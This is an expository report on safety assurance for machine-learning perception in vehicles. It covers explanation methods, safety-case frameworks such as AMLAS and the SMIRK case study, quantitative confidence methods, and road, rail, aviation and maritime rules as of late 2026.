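Unfaithful text can still help people find errors. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, examined 150 pairs of text and path from Alpamayo 1.5, chosen to cover varied scenes. They judged 50 of the texts unreliable, mostly because the text described something that wasn't there or that the images didn't support. Among the other 100, the path contradicted or departed from the text in 26 cases:

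| | Cases | Unsafe paths |
|---|---|---|
| Path matched the text | 74 | 2 (3%) |
| Path did not match | 26 | 7 (27%) |

Checking for mismatches would have caught seven of the nine unsafe paths and raised 19 false alarms. That is a useful warning signal, but it depends on people first removing the 50 unreliable texts, which nobody can do in a moving car. Automatic monitors made more mistakes than the human judges they were compared with. Giving the monitors the position of the lanes raised their F1 score, a combination of precision and recall, from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82. This improvement supports the concern about bends.

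### What kind of explanation the standards ask for

*Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, June 2026) uses three road-vehicle standards and a guide to machine-learning assurance to derive 19 criteria for the evidence needed at seven stages, from identifying hazards to investigating incidents. It then assesses whether each type of explanation could meet each criterion even if it worked perfectly.

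| Type of explanation | Meets | Partly meets | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactuals | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Text from the driving model | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM heat maps | 2 | 3 | 14 |

For example, ISO/PAS 8800 describes a chain of cause and effect, which might run from fog to a missed car to a failure to brake. SHAP ranks factors, and more data may improve the ranking but will not show how one factor causes another. A structural causal model is a diagram of arrows between variables, with an equation for each variable, so engineers can calculate what would happen if they removed the fog.

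Each method earned two points for meeting a criterion and one for partly meeting it. On hazard identification, the causal model scored 8 out of 8 and the best non-causal method scored 3. Priyadershi and colleagues consider causal methods necessary where they lead by at least 30% of the available points. By this rule, causal methods are necessary for identifying hazards, managing data and investigating incidents. At the other four stages, other methods did as well or better.

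The rubric covers only the type of output, not its accuracy. In one trial, researchers applied seven disturbances to 1,996 real driving clips and fitted a causal model to the results. The model linked brightness, darkness and image noise to changes in the vehicle's path, but missed the effects of fog, rain, motion blur and blocked sensors. A looser statistical threshold recovered the effect of fog. Comparing the disturbed clips with the clean ones revealed all seven effects. When the researchers tried to identify the disturbance from its consequences, they were right 30.4% of the time, slightly less than the 30.8% they would have achieved by always naming the most common one.

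The text was no better as a warning. It stayed the same in just over half of the disturbed cases where the path changed most.

All the researchers work for NVIDIA and scored the methods themselves, and they acknowledge that other readings of the standards would favour causal methods less. A more basic objection is that the standards require the safety analysis to contain a chain of cause and effect but don't require an explanation tool to produce it. A robustness test that adds fog to an image and changes nothing else measures a causal effect. An engineer can combine such tests with knowledge of the braking system to write the chain down. The rubric is most useful as a warning against submitting a SHAP ranking as if it were a chain of cause and effect.

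### Whether tested behaviour is enough

Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts on AI and certification in early 2024, all from Germany, Austria or Switzerland. All of them considered explainability important, but most development processes still lacked suitable methods. Practitioners often picked methods that were easy to use. SHAP was common, even though the interviewees knew the criticisms of it and doubted its reliability. The researchers conclude that explanations help developers find biases and failures but will probably play a limited part in certification, which needs complete and correct information. These are opinions from the researchers' own contacts, and the interviews didn't measure how many errors people find with and without explanations.

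One side of the dispute holds that explanations are unnecessary if a model behaves correctly. Fresz and colleagues cite a proposal by Landgrebe to replace explainable AI with precise specification, careful construction and testing. People already accept this approach for human operators. For example, an examiner licenses a pilot without being able to inspect the pilot's brain. *CoDANN II* argues that well-documented data and training explain a network better than we can explain complex human decisions.

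The comparison with pilots has a weakness, which *CoDANN II* also mentions. Long experience shows that humans can generally cope with situations outside their training, so a few hours of examination support a much broader conclusion. Nobody has comparable grounds for confidence in a network that mistakes a cone for a helicopter. Since no test covers every rare scene, an explanation method that reveals a network's reliance on a wrong cue can direct testers to a failure they would otherwise miss.

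EASA calls explainability a key property that any safety-related AI system should have. ISO 21448 recommends analysing whether decisions rest on relevant data or on accidental features of the dataset. But EASA also requires evidence about data, training and performance first, and considers explainability impractical without it. *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023), from the German industry and research network SafeTRANS, likewise treats explanation as a complement to safety, which has to be established by other means.

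The argument for basing approval on tested behaviour is therefore stronger. No heat map can show that a detector misses fewer than one stop sign in 20,000. An explanation belongs in the safety case when it leads to a test, as with the erased pylon, and the evidence is the result of that test.

Testing can't replace explanations for a controller who has to accept or reject each piece of advice, because the human check adds little if the controller can't judge the advice. Researchers can test whether explanations help by giving controllers a mixture of right and wrong advice, with and without explanations. Suppose controllers accept 95% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice without explanations, and 99% and 60% with them. The explanations would have made them more willing to agree and worse at catching errors.

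## Combining the evidence into one safety argument

The safety case has to connect different kinds of results to the claim that the vehicle is safe enough. These results include a percentage from a trial with controllers, a curve from a fog test and an error rate from a label audit, none of which establishes the claim by itself. One way to organise the safety case is to follow the stages of development. Another is to start from a list of what can go wrong with machine learning.

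### AMLAS: an argument for each stage of development

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) comes from the University of York. Paterson and colleagues, who developed it, divide the work into six stages:

| Stage | What the team has to show | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The component meets the safety requirements that the vehicle places on it | Descriptions of the system and its environment |
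| 2. Requirements | The requirements on the model are a valid translation of those on the component | Expert review or simulation |
| 3. Data | The datasets are good enough to develop and test the model | Checks of relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance |
| 4. Learning | The type of model and the way of training it are suitable | Development log, internal tests |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data that the developers have not used | Independent tests, proofs where possible |
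| 6. Deployment | The requirements still hold in the vehicle | Integration tests, monitoring |

Each stage has an argument pattern, a diagram with blanks for project details. The diagrams use Goal Structuring Notation, in which boxes of different shapes hold claims, reasoning, assumptions and evidence. The stage 5 pattern, for example, has one box for the test results and another for evidence that the test data can verify what the requirement was meant to achieve, so a team that supplies only a test score leaves the second box empty.

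A completed diagram can still contain a weak argument, because the pattern doesn't specify how much test data is enough. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous. They also list open questions, including how to define precise metrics for the safety requirements and how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds. AMLAS covers only the ML component, so the vehicle also needs a wider safety case.

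### The Landscape of AI Safety Concerns

Schnitzer and colleagues point out that AMLAS is generic and doesn't presume any particular weakness of machine learning. Their own method starts from known weaknesses:

1. List the AI safety concerns that apply to the project.
2. Break each concern down into specific goals.
3. For each goal, write verifiable requirements, which the evidence either meets or fails.
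4. Measure, correct and measure again until the model meets them all.

They demonstrate it on a track detector for a driverless regional train. The detector labels every pixel of a camera image as track or not track. Three of its concerns lead to these requirements (shortened):

| Concern | Goal | Verifiable requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Sound labelling process | Annotators follow quality guidelines and pass a test on them |
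| | Known accuracy and effect of errors | An inspector reviews more than x% of the labels; wrong labels change the model's score by no more than a set amount |
| | Automatic detection | Someone corrects or removes every image that a checking tool flags |
| Synthetic data | Similar performance | Scores on real and synthetic images differ by no more than a set amount |
| | Similar processing inside the network | Its internal signals on the two kinds of image differ by no more than a set amount |
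| Lack of robustness | Attacks are not relevant | Experts approve an argument for this |
| | Robust in the conditions of the ODD | The score reaches a set minimum in each condition |
| | No unknown weaknesses | The score reaches a set minimum on images from a search for weaknesses |

Labelling guidelines matter here because one annotator may mark only the metal rails and another the whole track. Schnitzer and colleagues worry most about systematic errors of this kind, since networks can often learn well despite random ones. To measure the effect of label errors, the team trains two copies of the model, one on accurate labels and one on deliberately altered ones, and compares them on the same accurate test set:

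|score(F_accurate) − score(F_altered)| ≤ ε.

This shows the effects of only the errors the team thought to introduce. The review requirement is also incomplete, because it specifies how many labels an inspector must look at but not how many may be wrong.

For synthetic data, Schnitzer and colleagues consider equal scores insufficient because the result depends so much on the datasets chosen. They therefore also compare the network's internal signals. They exclude deliberate attacks because these were very unlikely according to the project's risk analysis. For robustness, they set a separate minimum for each condition, such as sensor noise, droplets on the lens or bad lighting, so a good result in one cannot offset a bad one in another.

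All the thresholds are blank for experts to fill in. Schnitzer and colleagues also acknowledge that dealing with every concern does not produce an estimate of how likely the train is to cause harm.

### What the safe.trAIn project could and could not show

The safe.trAIn project applied the method to obstacle detection, using its list of 22 concerns. Zeller and Schnitzer report the outcome, which can be grouped as follows:

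| Outcome | Concerns |
|---|---|
| Usable test or measurement methods (9) | Data bias, wrong labels, poor representation, poor data splitting, over- and underfitting, lack of explainability, lack of robustness, hardware issues, operational data issues |
| Process evidence such as reviews and documents (8) | ODD specification, planning of performance requirements, development documentation, transparency to stakeholders, untrustworthy data sources, poor understanding of the data, model design, integration |
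| Not shown to be mitigated (4) | Gap between synthetic and real data (no sufficient demonstration found); corner cases (no reliable way to find them all or to recognise unfamiliar scenes); uncertainty (not addressed by the project); data drift (methods exist, but the project did not apply them) |
| Judged irrelevant (1) | Concept drift |

The first row shows only that methods exist, not that a particular train has passed. One of its entries also depends on the third row. Real images of all the bad conditions are scarce, so Schnitzer and colleagues test robustness on altered images. That evidence is reliable only to the extent that the altered images match real ones, and the project could not demonstrate that match.

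The unresolved concerns also tend to affect the same scenes. For example, a person lying on the track at night is a corner case that requires synthetic images, and the model's confidence is hard to check there. The safety case is therefore weakest for some of the situations obstacle detection is meant to handle.

### SMIRK: a complete safety case for a simulated car

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied all of AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians. SMIRK runs in a driving simulator, and its developers stress that nobody should use it in a real vehicle. They published the software as open source, along with the data and the safety case.

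They kept the operational design domain (ODD) as small as they could. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, upright and either standing still or moving in a straight line at constant speed. Even this small ODD required a two-year project and 34 items of evidence and argument, including 12 requirements on the ML component, 20 on its data and about 185 GB of images and annotations.

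When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a learned detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. An autoencoder then rejects images unlike the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone. The developers trained the detector on three simulated people and tested it on two others. Engineers from another partner company then verified it on three more: a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. These are the verification results:

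| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with at least two misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector could not meet the limit on false detections without the autoencoder. But the autoencoder also rejected real pedestrians, which raised the number missed within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972.

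Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets all its requirements, but their own figures cast doubt on this. The component had two or more misses in 2.3% of five-frame sequences, which is within the 3% limit in the results table but above the 1% limit in the written requirement.

The component also performed worse on one subgroup than its average miss rate indicates. All 2,762 additional misses occurred within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them involved the construction worker. If the three people appear in almost equal numbers of images at that range, as they do overall, the component's miss rate for the worker there was about 8%, above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, but not for the worker.

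If the autoencoder wrongly rejects an object, SMIRK keeps treating that object as an anomaly. The tests of the complete system did not reveal this problem. The car braked in all 25 scenarios with pedestrians, although two still ended in a collision because the person started only 15 or 20 metres away. Only four of the 25 involved the worker, and four successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%.

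Zeller and Schnitzer criticise the SMIRK safety case for being huge even though SMIRK's ODD is very restricted, and say it is unclear whether the safety case is complete and detailed enough. Paterson and colleagues see it as encouraging, independent evidence that AMLAS is usable. Both views are reasonable. The published figures let outsiders find the problem with the worker, but the developers overlooked it despite producing such a large safety case.

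### Why pieces of evidence do not simply add up

Every test of SMIRK used the same simulator, which produced the training images, labels, test images and final driving scenarios. If the simulated people don't look like real ones, all the results are misleading in the same way.

A real dataset can have a similar effect, for example if annotators never marked people lying on the track. A robustness test that adds fog to these images won't count a missed person lying down as an error. A calibration check will count a correct detection of that person as wrong. A coverage metric that counts images by weather and light won't show the gap. The developers then get good results from all three checks even though the detector ignores people lying down.

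A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that each of the three checks would pass an unsafe detector one time in ten. If these mistakes are independent, an unsafe detector passes all three with a probability of

0.1³ = one in 1,000.

Now suppose that half of each check's wrong passes come from the shared labelling flaw. The flaw then lets an unsafe detector through all three checks 5% of the time, so the probability is about one in 20. If the developers were 80% confident in the detector beforehand, and a safe detector always passes, the remaining doubt is

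0.2 × 0.05 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05) ≈ 1.2%.

With independent checks it would be 0.025%, about one-fiftieth of that.

### When the ODD is wrong

An error in the ODD can affect even more of the evidence, because developers derive the data requirements, the tests and the monitors from it. Suppose that the ODD for a regional train lists only daylight and dusk, because the line was surveyed in summer, when even the last train, at eight in the evening, runs before dark. In December it is dark by five, so the evening trains run in darkness, which the ODD omits.

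| Evidence | Result | Why it misses the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Data coverage | Images of every listed light level | Darkness is not on the list |
| Robustness test | Performance acceptable down to dusk | The test stops at dusk |
| Calibration | 90% confidence is right 90% of the time | The calibration set has no night images |
| ODD monitor | Train is within its permitted hours | The monitor checks only the clock |

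Each result is correct for the conditions in the ODD, so improving any of the methods would not help. Running the detector in shadow mode in December would reveal the error, because it would be tested in the railway's actual conditions, whether or not the ODD includes them.

Zeller and Schnitzer call an inadequate ODD a major safety concern for the entire development. To argue that its ODD was sufficiently complete, their project documented a careful process for defining and maintaining it. That is probably the best available evidence, but all the measurements then depend on a claim of completeness that nobody can measure. Paterson and colleagues likewise say that assuring an ODD's completeness is still a subject of research.

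### Redundancy and shared failures

Shared causes also limit the benefit of a second detector, as in the earlier example of a parked van that hides a child from both camera and lidar. Even a small overlap matters. If each detector misses 1% of people and a tenth of those misses have a shared cause, the rate at which both miss the same person is

0.1% + (0.9%)² ≈ 0.11%,

or about one in 925, compared with one in 10,000 if all the misses were independent. Nearly all of this comes from the shared cause. Halving the other misses of both detectors would reduce the total only from 0.108% to 0.102%.

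Two networks of different designs still share failures if they learned from the same labels. The case for assuming that a camera and a lidar fail independently is stronger in darkness, since a lidar supplies its own light, but both can fail in dense fog. By the rule of three, showing that the joint miss rate is at most one in 10,000 takes 30,000 independent encounters without a joint miss. Developers who want to avoid this test need a convincing physical reason why the two sensors would not fail together.

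How the vehicle combines the channels also matters. A car that brakes when either of two detectors reports a person has fewer misses but more false alarms. In SMIRK, a detection has to pass further checks before the car brakes, which reduces false alarms but increases misses.

### Doubts about context, evidence and inference

A safety case therefore also has to explain why its argument deserves confidence. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, by Burton and Herd, looks for doubt in three places: the context that the argument takes for granted, the evidence, and the inference from the evidence to the claim. One of their examples is a pedestrian detector with a monitor for unfamiliar inputs:

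| Place | Doubt | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Nobody can define an unfamiliar input precisely without a full description of the familiar ones | Detect all obstacles, human or not; restrict the environment |
| Evidence | Unfamiliar inputs are rare, so it is hard to measure how well the monitor works | Dedicated tests, including synthetic data |
| Inference | It is unclear how much unfamiliar inputs contribute to the failure rate | Experiments on how often they occur and whether they cause errors |

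The first remedy, a detector for all obstacles, is attractive because it doesn't need a definition of a pedestrian. The second reintroduces the gap between synthetic and real images.

Burton and Herd also distinguish four levels of uncertainty: randomness in the world, statistical uncertainty in a measurement, uncertainty about whether the evidence is complete and relevant, and uncertainty about whether engineers understand the situation well enough to know what to measure. A confidence interval covers only the first two. SMIRK's miss rate comes from more than 90,000 images, so its statistical uncertainty is small, but that does not show that the detector would recognise real people. Burton and Herd conclude that developers may have to restrict where the system operates to make the argument convincing.

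### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason why a claim in the safety case might not hold. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, describe two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim that may still be true. In SMIRK, the miss rate for the construction worker rebuts the claim that the component works whatever a pedestrian looks like, and the reliance on one simulator undercuts the claim that it would work on a real road.

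Reviewers write each defeater into the argument, and the developers either answer it with a new claim and new evidence or change the system. Reviewers can also look for doubts the developers missed by building a counter-case, an argument that the system is unsafe. This is a good defence against collecting only favourable evidence, but it depends on someone thinking of the problem.

Developers may also dismiss a defeater too easily. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasons for including or dismissing each one, the assumptions behind it and how serious it could be. A reviewer can then check the reasoning and reopen the question if an assumption changes. The track detector's exclusion of attacks is a good candidate for such a record because it depends on a judgement of how likely attacks are.

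### Putting a number on confidence

Some researchers calculate confidence in the whole argument. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, use subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. The uncertainty has the same formula as in CUBICS, the method described earlier for estimating performance by situation. For r successes and s failures, the other two are

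b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2).

One example is a traffic-cone detector that found 2,334 cones in tests and missed 106. These results give the claim about its performance a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. The method then updates this opinion while the car drives. If the detector misses too many cones, the method turns belief into disbelief at once, a deliberate departure from the usual Bayesian calculation.

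Caution is needed with the starting numbers because the share of cones found isn't the probability that the detector is good enough. If the cones were independent, the test would make it almost certain that the detector meets a 90% recall requirement and fails a 97% one, yet the belief would be 0.956 in both cases.

The uncertainty of 0.001 also reflects only the number of cones, so Herd and Heinemann use judgement to add more for doubts about the dataset. If an assessor raises the uncertainty to 0.1 and reduces belief and disbelief in proportion, the expected probability (belief plus half the uncertainty) falls from 0.96 to 0.91. At 0.2, it falls to 0.87. Choosing 0.2 instead of 0.1 therefore lowers the result by more than four percentage points, while the test's sampling error is less than one.

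The usual rule for combining opinions assumes that they are based on independent evidence. If the safety argument counts two reports on the same 2,440 cones separately, the calculated uncertainty halves even though no additional cones were tested.

A Bayesian network can represent such dependence. It is a diagram of claims, causes and test results, with a table of probabilities for each. The earlier calculation with the shared labelling flaw is a small example. Burton and Herd object that these methods need reliable confidence values for every part of the argument, and that these values are uncertain and subjective. Bloomfield and colleagues call the calculus of confidence "very much a research topic". *Defeater Cards* adds that people can manipulate the numbers to create an illusion of rigour.

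These objections are strong enough that a calculated confidence should not be the basis for deciding whether a vehicle goes into service. But even a network with rough inputs can help a team choose what to test next. In the earlier example, a fourth check on the old dataset would leave the doubt at 1.2%, because the same flaw would let an unsafe detector pass. A check on newly recorded and independently labelled data, with the same one-in-ten chance of passing an unsafe detector, would reduce the doubt to about 0.1%.

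## What the rules for road, rail, air and sea accept

Someone has to decide whether a remaining doubt of 1.2%, or 0.1%, is small enough to put a vehicle into service. Each transport sector gives that decision to different people, under rules that range from binding law to voluntary guidance. This was the position in early December 2026:

| Rules | Legal force | Scope | Who judges the evidence | Highest criticality for ML |
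|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road: ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | AI in series-production vehicles, except mopeds | The manufacturer and its assessors | No ceiling in its scope |
| Road: UN rules on automated driving | Adopted in June 2026, probably in force from January 2027 | Vehicles that do all the driving themselves | Approval authorities, or the manufacturer where the law relies on self-certification | No ceiling; covers driverless cars |
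| Road: US federal standards | Binding, but none yet on how well an automated system must drive | New vehicles | The manufacturer first, NHTSA afterwards | No ceiling |
| Air: ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | Supervised models that do not learn in operation | The aviation authority | Level C |
| Rail: EN 50126 and EN 50716 | Established standards, but without a method for ML | Railway systems and software | An independent assessor | None set for ML |
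| Sea: IMO code for autonomous ships | Non-mandatory since July 2026 | Cargo ships | The flag state | No ceiling, but people must be able to take over |

Only aviation plans to exclude machine learning above a certain criticality. The other sectors have not established that it is safe enough for their worst hazards, and leave that question to the safety case and its reviewers.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and the older road standards

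ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO issues when a field needs guidance before a full international standard is ready. ISO's catalogue already lists it as due for revision.

For the AI parts of a vehicle, the specification covers the random hardware errors and systematic errors addressed by ISO 26262, as well as the output insufficiencies addressed by ISO 21448, such as missing a pedestrian in fog. Manufacturers still need the two older standards for the rest of the vehicle.

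ISO/PAS 8800 describes how to build an assurance argument, but Zeller and Schnitzer point out that it doesn't specify which AI safety requirements the system must fulfil. Two manufacturers could both follow it, with one requiring a recall of 90% and the other 99%, if each could justify its figure. The specification also doesn't cover the details of particular methods. ISO's example of such a method is the deep neural network, which most camera detectors use.

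### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted matching rules for automated driving systems under two treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, manufacturers that get a vehicle approved in one member country can sell it in the others without further checks. The 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, Canada and China, has no such mutual recognition.

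Reports differ on when the rules take effect. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expected January 2027, while WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) puts the date about a month after adoption. January is more plausible for the 1958 agreement, because its members have six months to object to a new regulation.

The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and small four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. It doesn't cover driver assistance, so it doesn't apply to a system like Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

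Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system and credible test environments, and they will have to show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. They will also have to monitor its performance on the road and report the results. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the version for the 1998 agreement, also lists a safety case and validation in simulation, on a test track and in real traffic.

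The rules contain few fixed pass marks. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The general standard is that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. That is stricter than matching the average driver, the comparison behind Waymo's crash statistics. There is no agreed crash rate for competent drivers, so the manufacturer has to propose one and the authority decides whether to accept it.

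Shortly before the vote, experts were still discussing what a car must respond to. In May 2026, they considered adding animals to the definition of "other road users", and some asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. They postponed the question to a later meeting. An annex to the draft already described the behaviour of animals in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists.

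The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the UN rules on automated driving but called them a beginning rather than a "definitive validation" of the technology (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*). That seems right, since the drafting group is still working on guidance on how authorities should interpret the rules.

### The United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. A driverless car that keeps its steering wheel and pedals and meets existing safety standards needs no federal approval of its driving software. *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains that NHTSA relies on investigations and recalls if problems appear later, and that rules vary by state. NHTSA's follow-up on crash reports helped lead to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls between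 June 2025 and July 2026.

A vehicle without manual controls may not meet standards written for human drivers. If so, its maker has to ask for an exemption, and one ground for granting it is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a new way of granting these exemptions. A manufacturer can start with a small, slow service in one area, and NHTSA can later widen or change the conditions. This staged approach suits learned components fairly well, because each stage can produce evidence for the next.

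In March 2026, NHTSA also began work on performance requirements for automated driving. The law firm Sidley describes an earlier item on the agency's agenda, under which manufacturers would have to test a list of driving skills. By law, a federal safety standard must be practicable and "stated in objective terms", and its test procedures must let manufacturers make sure that their vehicles comply.

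This may be hard to reconcile with the UN rules, even though the United States voted for them. An objective test might require a car to stop for a dummy pedestrian in the road 50 metres ahead, but whether a safety case is convincing depends partly on who reads it. The vote obliges NHTSA to put the rules through its own rule-making process but does not require it to adopt them unchanged.

Progress is likely to be slow. In July 2026, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million consortium with an affiliate of SAE International to develop performance standards. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* (2026) reports that Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, a campaign group, said this work should not replace binding federal requirements. The House's larger transport bill did not include the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which would have created a federal framework.

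### Aviation's limit at level C

Aviation engineers give each function a development assurance level according to the worst effect of its failure:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure |
|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft and many deaths |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin or a much higher workload for the crew, possibly with injuries |
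| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work for the crew |
| E | No effect on safety |

The draft of ED-324/ARP6983 that SAE International and EUROCAE presented in August 2025 covers systems only up to level C and the corresponding levels for air traffic systems on the ground. If the safety analysis assigns a higher level to the part containing the model, developers can't use the guideline. The drafting committee set this limit to protect against the uncertainties of a new technology. For the same reason, the draft excludes models that continue to learn in operation.

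A machine-learning model at level C may still contribute to a function whose failure could destroy the aircraft. Under ARP4754A, the guideline for whole systems, engineers can sometimes divide a level A function between two independent parts, with one at level A and the other no lower than C. A learned runway detector might help to guide a landing if a conventional system at level A could prevent a crash on its own. The developers would have to show that the two parts are independent, which would be difficult if both used the same camera.

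The guideline is late. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. In late October, EUROCAE's working group page, *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Reports with worked examples and an analysis of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, should follow in mid-2027.

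### EASA's proposals

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, but they don't yet apply to particular kinds of aircraft or service. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to build them into the rules for each area, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. A paper EASA presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026 still listed only the first proposal (EASA, 2026).

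EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue of its Concept Paper on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and logic) and "Level 3" systems. The numbered levels describe the human role and are separate from levels A to E. At Level 1 the system assists a person, at Level 2 it works with a person and can act under supervision, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention. A Level 1 system could still be critical if a pilot had only seconds to act on its advice.

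These documents set objectives more than methods. Werner and colleagues note that developers have no regulatory guidance on which tools and methods to use for meeting EASA's objectives. An applicant therefore has to agree with the authority on what evidence will be sufficient, and EASA encourages discussing this early in a project.

EASA also wants developers to assess the AI tools they use. If people fully and independently check a tool's output, the tool may need no qualification. If a company relies on the output without such a check, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. For example, a program that labels training images would need little scrutiny if independent annotators checked every label.

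Some pilots worry that regulators will be too lenient. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the pilots' association ECA holds that the label "AI" does not justify less control or understanding of a system. EASA likewise maintains that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations.

### Rail: established standards without a method for ML

EN 50126 governs how railway engineers specify and demonstrate safety for a whole system, and EN 50716 covers software. Zeller and Schnitzer found in 2025 that only EN 50716 addressed AI, with a general description of the difficulties of AI in Annex C. Neither standard explained how to develop a machine-learning component or assure its safety.

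Railway developers therefore have to combine documents from different sources. The safe.trAIn project took its system and safety activities from EN 50126 and its ML activities from AMLAS and a general ISO/IEC framework. An independent assessor would review the resulting safety case before the train entered service. Zeller and Schnitzer warn that work from the car industry transfers only in part because certification requirements differ.

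The lack of an upper limit gives a railway company no advantage, because the developer of an obstacle detector for trains has to persuade the assessor that the method is suitable as well as that the detector is good enough. The developer of a level C aircraft component can at least prepare for a specific set of objectives, even if they are still in draft.

### The code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July as a non-mandatory code for cargo ships. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) says that, after a period of gathering experience, a mandatory code is to be adopted by July 2030 and enter into force in January 2032. gCaptain notes that the question of extending the code to passenger ships remains open.

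The flag state (the country where the ship is registered) judges the evidence. The full text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), sets the general aim of achieving the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. The company seeking approval agrees the evaluation criteria and an assessment plan with the flag state. Once the company has tested the individual systems and the authorities have accepted any simulation results, it can obtain a provisional certificate to operate in a limited area during testing.

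If the ship changes flag, it needs a new certificate, which the new flag state should issue only when fully satisfied that the ship complies. But two states can accept different evidence. The code's software principles require reliability, robustness and freedom from unintended bias, but set no numerical threshold for any of them.

The code is more specific about operating conditions. Each autonomous system needs its own ODD and should be able to detect whether it is operating inside that ODD. If one system leaves its ODD but the ship as a whole can still operate safely, the ship is in a degraded state. If the ship leaves its overall operating limits, it must enter a fallback state planned in advance. A learned lookout would therefore need something like the runtime monitors described earlier, with the same problems of missed and false alarms.

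A human master remains responsible for the ship, even when the master is ashore. Crew and remote operators should always be able to take over, with "ample time" and enough information to understand the situation. This condition is hard for a lookout system to meet, because a remote operator can't take over in time to avoid a small boat that neither the system nor the operator has noticed.

The code also requires software to be transparent and explainable for all its decision-making. A deep neural network could hardly meet this requirement if it is read literally. However, its stated purpose is to give the relevant staff an appropriate understanding of the technology, including how developers built it and what data they used. Good documentation could provide much of that.

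Classification societies set technical rules for ships and inspect the ships, and they often issue certificates on behalf of flag states. One such society, DNV, also publishes a recommended practice on the assurance of AI-enabled systems. Such guidance can help a shipbuilder organise the evidence, but the flag state still decides whether to accept it.

### How the EU AI Act reaches vehicles

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. These requirements mostly do not apply directly to cars, trains, aircraft and marine equipment. Instead, the Act amends each sector's existing laws so that the European Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes new technical rules. Article 108 makes this change for aviation, and NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response.

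The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The 2027 date applies to uses listed in the Act itself, which include safety components in the management of road traffic. A machine-learning system that controls traffic lights could therefore come under the Act directly in 2027. The 2028 date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, but a train maker's duties will depend on when the Commission changes the railway rules.

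Even if the Act applied directly, it wouldn't specify how good a detector must be. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and sufficiently representative data, but leaves others to define both.

### Should the rules set numerical limits?

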